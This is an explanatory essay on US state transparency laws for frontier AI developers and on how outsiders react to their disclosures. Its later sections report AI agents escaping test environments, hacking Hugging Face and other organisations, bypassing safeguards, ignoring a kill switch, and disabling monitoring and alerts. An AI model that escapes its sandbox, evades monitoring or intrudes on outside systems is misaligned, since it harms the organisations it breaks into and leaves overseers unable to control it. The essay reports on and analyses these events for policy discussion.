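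**Investors** are used to reading long documents, and analysts can do the work for them. A $1 million penalty gives them little to worry about, since it is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for a larger company. The European maximum is more serious, since a company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €300 million.

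The greater danger for investors is that an accident would ruin the company. This gives them some interest in safety, but less than the public has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $50 billion can save $1 billion by skipping a safeguard, but this creates a 1 percent chance of an accident that would destroy the company and cause $500 billion of harm. Shareholders gain from skipping the safeguard because their expected loss is only $0.5 billion, even though the expected harm is $5 billion. Clearer disclosure would not change this calculation, because the law does not make shareholders pay for harm beyond the value of their shares.

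**Insurers** could correct part of this by charging risky developers more, or by refusing to cover customers who use their models. To set a price, they need to know how often AI causes losses and how large they are. No developer's safety framework provides that information, and the incident reports that might help are confidential. Excluding all generative AI is simpler, because the insurer then doesn't need to find out which developer is the most careful. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

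**Employees** are in a much better position. They understand the documents, often know about a model before its release, and have skills that rival developers want. A published framework is useful to them even if it tells them nothing new, because they can compare it with what happens at work. For example, if an engineer thinks a test was too short and the framework promised a longer one, she has evidence of a violation rather than just her opinion.

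California's SB 53 protects only some of the employees who might report a developer's violations. It covers "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who raised the concern and quarterly reports to directors. Other employees, such as salespeople and ordinary programmers, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group that qualifies. The new protection also does not extend to employees who go to a newspaper, which is often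 how the public hears about problems inside a company.

**Researchers and journalists** can interpret disclosures for everyone else. They can compare frameworks, notice when a developer drops a promise from the latest version, and summarize a hundred-page system card in a few paragraphs. They have no direct power over developers, so their influence depends on whether publicity hurts the developer.

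Readers' main difficulty is that they cannot check most of what developers disclose. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal protection for outside evaluators, so that people could test models without fear of being sued, but SB 53 does not include it. The law requires a developer to state the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

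### Harm to people who are not customers

A restaurant's customers are the ones who risk food poisoning, and they can avoid that risk by eating somewhere else. But the people who would suffer most from an AI catastrophe may never have used the model. If an AI system helped a terrorist start a pandemic, people could catch the disease even if they had canceled their subscriptions.

If a developer has 100 million customers in a world of 8 billion people, and a risk threatens everyone equally, only 1.25 percent of the expected harm falls on its customers. Even if they all read and understood the transparency report and insisted on every safeguard worth having for their own protection, they would have no selfish reason to demand more to protect everyone else. Each customer is also only one of 100 million, so he cannot noticeably reduce his own risk by leaving. He may leave out of concern for other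 people, but markets do not reliably produce that kind of pressure.

Toxic pollution is a closer comparison than restaurant hygiene, because a factory's neighbors are usually not its customers. But the neighbors know they live near it, and there are few enough of them to organize. Nobody can predict who the victims of a cyberattack or a pandemic will be. Almost anyone could be one, so the potential victims resemble the scattered users who tend to lose political fights over disclosure.

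Of the ways outsiders might react to developers' disclosures, political pressure seems the most likely to protect people who are not customers, since almost everyone can vote. Voters will rarely read a safety framework themselves, but campaign groups can use one to argue for a stricter law, and legislators can use it to learn what developers already do. Politicians do not always side with developers. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a spending bill.

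### Security, secrets and disclosure for show

Publishing more information about a dangerous technology can make it more dangerous. A report that describes exactly how a tester got a model to explain how to produce a pathogen would help someone who wanted to do the same. A detailed account of how a developer guards its model could help a foreign intelligence service steal it. Developers can also lose money if competitors copy methods that took years to develop.

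The state laws therefore let developers remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is sensible, but it weakens disclosure where the stakes are highest, because alarming test results are more likely than reassuring ones to contain details that a developer has good reason to withhold. Readers then have to trust the developer's judgment about what to leave out, and a company may claim trade secrecy to hide something that is merely embarrassing.

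An auditor can help. In Illinois, the auditor will have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so a developer could pass with a framework that demands very little.

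A more basic objection is that companies will produce impressive documents without becoming any safer. British companies could comply with the modern slavery law by publishing a statement that said nothing useful. The AI laws are stricter in some respects: they list ten topics that a framework must address, prohibit materially false or misleading statements, and penalize developers that don't follow their own frameworks. New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's requires them to describe how they "approach" it.

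But the penalties for breaking a framework also give developers a reason to promise less. A prosecutor could enforce a promise to test every model "for at least four weeks" much more easily than a promise to test models "for an appropriate period," which would be very hard to break. The law also excuses a false statement made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances, which protects honest mistakes but makes vaguely optimistic statements hard to punish. A framework could therefore become less informative after a state makes it binding. Readers can partly guard against this by comparing each version with the last, since developers must publicly justify important changes.

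### What officials can do with the reports

Officials are the only direct users of incident reports, because all three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the states may choose whether to review those reports, while they must review the ones developers submit.

The reports will also leave out many events that most people would consider serious. Under all three states' laws, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. The same is broadly true when a developer loses control of a model. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must still occur outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increase catastrophic risk. If spies copied a frontier model and did nothing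 with it for a year, the developer would apparently have no incident to report during that year.

The public will eventually get some information secondhand. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. New York must start a year later and Illinois a year after that. But the information must be anonymized and aggregated, and "developers reported four incidents" puts no pressure on any of them. With so few companies, some readers may guess, perhaps wrongly, which one was responsible.

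One benefit of confidentiality is that a developer may be franker with an emergency agency than with a newspaper, and officials can pass on a warning without naming its source. California and Illinois can share incident reports with their legislatures, other state agencies and the federal government. New York's office can share them with other government bodies. A confidential report can therefore lead to pressure on a developer, but only if an official decides to apply it.

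Officials need expertise and money to act on what frontier AI developers disclose. New York has gone furthest in providing both. It gives the work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services and charges the largest developers for the cost. The office can also write new rules, which could, for example, require more information after an incident. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final version of the law kept this power, although amendments brought much of the rest closer to California's law. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will also affect how other states and countries govern AI.

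Experts can understand a disclosure and still have no power over the developer's decision. Mortgage lending disclosure was effective in large part because regulators could block a lender's merger. None of the three state laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. An attorney general can seek a penalty if a document is missing or false, or if the developer has broken its own framework. But if the documents are complete and truthful, and reveal a risk the developer has decided to accept, the laws provide no obvious way to make it reconsider. Customers cannot sue under these laws because only the attorney general can.

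States could instead use their power as buyers by refusing to buy from developers whose safety frameworks they consider weak. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would leave states' purchasing rules in place. Officials would have a choice that most citizens lack, since an agency can weigh the harm to people who are not customers. But a developer would change its plans only if the state contracts were valuable enough to keep.

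A bill under negotiation in the Senate would go much further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. With that power, a federal official who read an alarming risk assessment could block the model before its release. The draft would also override state AI laws, so the federal government might need to collect the information itself.

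## Do frontier AI developers change when others react to their disclosures?

The new state laws don't let officials block a model, so people alarmed by what a frontier AI developer has disclosed need some other way to make it change. In 2026 they tried several. Campaigners accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, a researcher publicly resigned, and California sued. OpenAI changed some of its practices that year, but it had also discovered that its models were breaking into other organizations' computers, and it might have acted on that even if nobody else had known.

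### Can a reaction arrive in time?

Developers have plenty to lose if others react badly to their disclosures. They need revenue, a small number of very skilled employees and large sums from investors, and they want governments to let them keep building. But each also wants to keep up with its rivals, and a safeguard that delays a model by two months makes that harder even if everyone outside the company approves of it.

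A model's transparency report may appear only on the day of release, when reactions to it can do little to change that model. But developers are nearly always working on another model, so a complaint about one release may come early enough to affect the next, whereas an employer who has already decided to close a plant has no similar opportunity to respond.

Like other disclosers, developers learn more from a complaint than from a lost sale. A company whose sales are growing fast may not notice that a customer has left.

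### Scoring developers in public

Since 2023, a group led by Stanford University researchers has scored developers on how much they disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 items, giving one point for each item a developer had made public about its leading model. The items covered the model's inputs, such as data, labor and electricity, as well as its capabilities, risks and users.

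According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to improve. Eight of the ten companies contested some of their scores before publication, which suggests that they cared how they were rated.

| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
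| 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies' reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 | 40 | 95 |

All eight developers scored in both of the first two editions of the index improved in 2024, by 19 points on average, although AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI only one. The rise may partly reflect a change in how the information was collected. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same list of 100 items but asked companies to fill in a report, which could include facts that were not yet public. On average, companies used these reports to disclose something new about 16.6 of the items.

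The index got companies to publish more, but some of the new disclosures were very modest. Several companies, for example, stated for the first time that they used no human labor to create their training data. A company can earn points this way without changing how it builds its models.

The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) revised the list of items and made several harder to satisfy (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). It also scored xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and each got only 14 points. Without them, the average would have been between 45 and 46.

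Still, some companies clearly disclosed less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and electricity it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2, though the new list of indicators probably accounts for part of these drops.

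These five companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may demand more information than consumers do, or smaller developers may see openness as a way to stand out.

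The index measures what a developer publishes, so even a perfect score would not prove that a model was safe. A few items do require action, such as testing a model's risks before release. But a developer that found an alarming risk, described it fully and released the model anyway would still get the points.

Studies of facial recognition provide better evidence that public scoring can improve an AI product. Bommasani and colleagues describe a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that found systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found that all three companies had considerably reduced these gaps in accuracy. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not tested, had gaps about as large as those first found at the other three companies.

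The comparison suggests that being named made a difference, although companies in the two groups may have differed in other ways. The scores also measured the fault directly, because researchers could run the same photographs through every system and count the errors. There is no agreed test for how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

All three editions of the transparency index came out before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they can't show whether developers respond better to a legal duty than to a voluntary ranking.

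### Two arguments about safety frameworks

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated its cybersecurity risk "high". OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards on models with that rating, to stop them from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, compared the framework with the report on the new model and concluded that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards.

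Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's reply that it had complied with the law and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI conceded the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, although it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had supported SB 53, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

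Supporters of published frameworks hope for this kind of scrutiny. An intermediary read two long documents within days, noticed what it thought was a broken promise, and could tell OpenAI exactly what was wrong. But there is no sign that the company withdrew the model or added the safeguards, and California's attorney general would not say whether he was investigating.

OpenAI may have been right about what its framework meant, but it clarified the rule in the report on the model the rule applied to. If a developer can do that, it can decide what it promised after deciding what to release, and a prosecutor would find it hard to prove a violation.

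Later that month, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its safety framework to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic itself published the change, and SB 53 would have required it to publish and justify any important change anyway. Disclosure made the retreat easy to see but did not prevent it, even though Anthropic could presumably predict the criticism.

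The exception for close competition suggests that the company was more worried about falling behind. SB 53's penalties for breaking a framework may also have contributed. But a company worried only about penalties could have deleted the pledge without tying it to competitors.

### The Hugging Face breach

Events in the summer of 2026 provoked a much stronger response. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were running as agents (programs that pursue a task on their own) and were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

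Hugging Face detected and announced the attack, which no safety framework or transparency report had revealed. On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI claims that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it days later. One of the models had not been released, so customers had no transparency report on it.

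In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent checks. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation that month and soon issued a subpoena.

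OpenAI promised better controls on its agents and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also reviewed its models' past activity, notified organizations they had affected, and published its findings. In late September, it disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. It paused training after an agent bypassed several safeguards and did not respond to a "kill switch", according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

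OpenAI had good reasons to do some of this without outside pressure. California alleges that swarms of agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones. A company in that position would want better monitoring even if it could keep what happened secret. The pause in training followed a failure that OpenAI could observe for itself.

Outside pressure better explains the published reports, because OpenAI could have fixed its mistakes without describing them publicly. It might have published the reports to reassure customers and officials, to help other companies defend themselves, or to get its own account out before somebody else's.

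Anthropic also made a disclosure soon afterwards, announcing before the end of July that its models had broken out of test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations. Meta has reported similar problems, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A developer might reasonably search its own records after reading about OpenAI, much as employers improved safety after OSHA publicized a penalty at a nearby workplace. But the companies might have found these incidents anyway.

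It is unclear how much safer the changes made OpenAI's models. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's report alone whether the new safeguards were inadequate or the company had become better at finding faults.

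### Whose reactions mattered?

Customers seem to have put little pressure on OpenAI. In August, The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* that the company's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. By late September the figure was close to $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but there is no sign that revenue fell.

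Some customers may still have left. If a company lost 5 percent of its business to a safety scandal while the rest grew by half, its revenue would still rise by more than 40 percent. Its managers would notice the departures only if they looked for them, and such fast growth gives them little reason to look.

Employees are harder for developers to ignore. Some AI workers published an open letter in July 2026, and California's complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees that people could irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of gambling with lives.

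On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. The resignation probably did not cause the announcement, since OpenAI is unlikely to have written a national policy in a few hours. Within two days, chief executive Sam Altman had told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down. Telling them directly suggests he thought their opinion mattered. However, California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, which would be another way of responding to their concerns.

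Investors had a clear interest in the matter, because OpenAI had confidentially filed in June to sell shares to the public (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). A company preparing for a stock market listing has reason to avoid lawsuits and surprises, but also to show rapid growth, which could make a long pause in training more costly. No investor is known to have made funding for OpenAI conditional on better safeguards.

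Rivals' promises may have had more influence. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that American developers slow down together, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman agreed that developers should pace their work and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed publicly. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that developers use, did not agree, saying that unsafe laboratories should shut down and that developers were already liable for any damage.

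Matching pledges address the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise in February, because a company that slows down with its rivals does not fall behind them. But developers give up very little by making these pledges until one of them has to delay a model. The leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed an accord at the White House in September promising strong internal controls, but it is not binding either.

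Government inquiries put the most direct pressure on OpenAI, though not all of them began with a disclosure about safety. Lyn describes a subpoena from 42 states in June, a month before the breach, about matters such as advertising and the handling of consumer data. After the breach, the demands became much more threatening. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it.

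California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that its testing was strictly controlled. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had found. It also said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behavior, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

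The lawsuit's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not violations of SB 53. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful practices, so a breach of another statute could still become part of the case. But the state does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53. The older laws also let the state ask for more than a fine, and it is seeking a court order that would make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

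The fines California is seeking from OpenAI would hardly matter on their own. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts the requested penalty at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The court could count many more violations, for instance by including misleading statements, but an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would still threaten the company far more.

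A lawsuit makes clear to the company what people object to, but it is slow. California filed its lawsuit four months after the breach, when OpenAI had already announced most of its changes. The lawsuit can't have caused those changes, although OpenAI might have made them because it expected to be sued.

### Fighting the rules and asking for more

Some developers responded to the prospect of disclosure by fighting it. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to reveal information about their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Earlier, OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin, the SB 53 supporter who later criticized its framework. He says OpenAI demanded his communications with legislators about the bill and used its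 legal dispute with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaching another company's security. It also wanted stronger protections to stop models from getting around their developers' controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, OpenAI dropped its opposition to four other California bills, and the governor signed two of them the next day.

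This is a large change in OpenAI's public position, but it may not reflect greater caution. AI Central argues that large developers benefit from audits and reporting duties because they can afford lawyers and compliance teams, while smaller competitors may not be able to. It also objects that that September's proposals did not address the weak test environment that caused the breach.

The first argument is plausible and has parallels in the history of disclosure, such as large food companies coming to support nutrition labels. The second is a little unfair to OpenAI, whose August proposal did concern the security of models in testing. A company can want a law both to prevent a real danger and to inconvenience competitors. For safety, it matters whether OpenAI has adopted the practices it wants the law to require, and its support for a bill is not evidence that it has.

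### Does it pay to be candid?

Developers have reason to think that disclosure doesn't help them. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report about agents that disabled monitoring and a later research paper that found more capable models harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company might conclude that it is safer to publish less, or not to look for such problems. Advocates also gave OpenAI little credit for disclosing. "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," said David Krueger, the founder of a group that opposes the race to build more powerful AI, in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

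But California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. OpenAI disclosed more than 80 incidents to an office that had already subpoenaed the company. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had made public. These are incidents that OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks on other organizations. In the complaint, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI otherwise supplied mostly blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If he is right, OpenAI would not have avoided the lawsuit by keeping quiet, and fuller answers might have helped it.

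A mandate can reduce the penalty for candor because it also applies to competitors. Suppose two developers each lose control of their agents 80 times in a year, and one publishes every case while the other publishes five. Customers and journalists will naturally think the first is much more dangerous. If the law makes both publish every case and defines a case the same way for both, each reports 80 and the honest company no longer looks worse. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, objects that developers still largely decide how to disclose incidents and what information reaches researchers and officials.

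A law would have to require monitoring as well as reporting, as OpenAI has proposed. If the second developer monitors its agents badly and notices only half the incidents, it will truthfully report 40. Businesses that don't look for forced labor in their supply chains can likewise truthfully report less. The incident reports that the three states require are confidential, so they let officials compare developers but don't improve the reputation of a company that is more open than its rivals.

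A disclosure mandate does less to address the worry that developers who hold back will lose out to competitors. It can make every developer publish its framework, but it does not make any of them wait. If Anthropic restored its pledge to pause, SB 53 would require it to keep that pledge, while a competitor that had never made one could continue training. Readers could see which company had been more careful, but that company would still have to hope that its customers, employees and investors valued caution more than having the better model.
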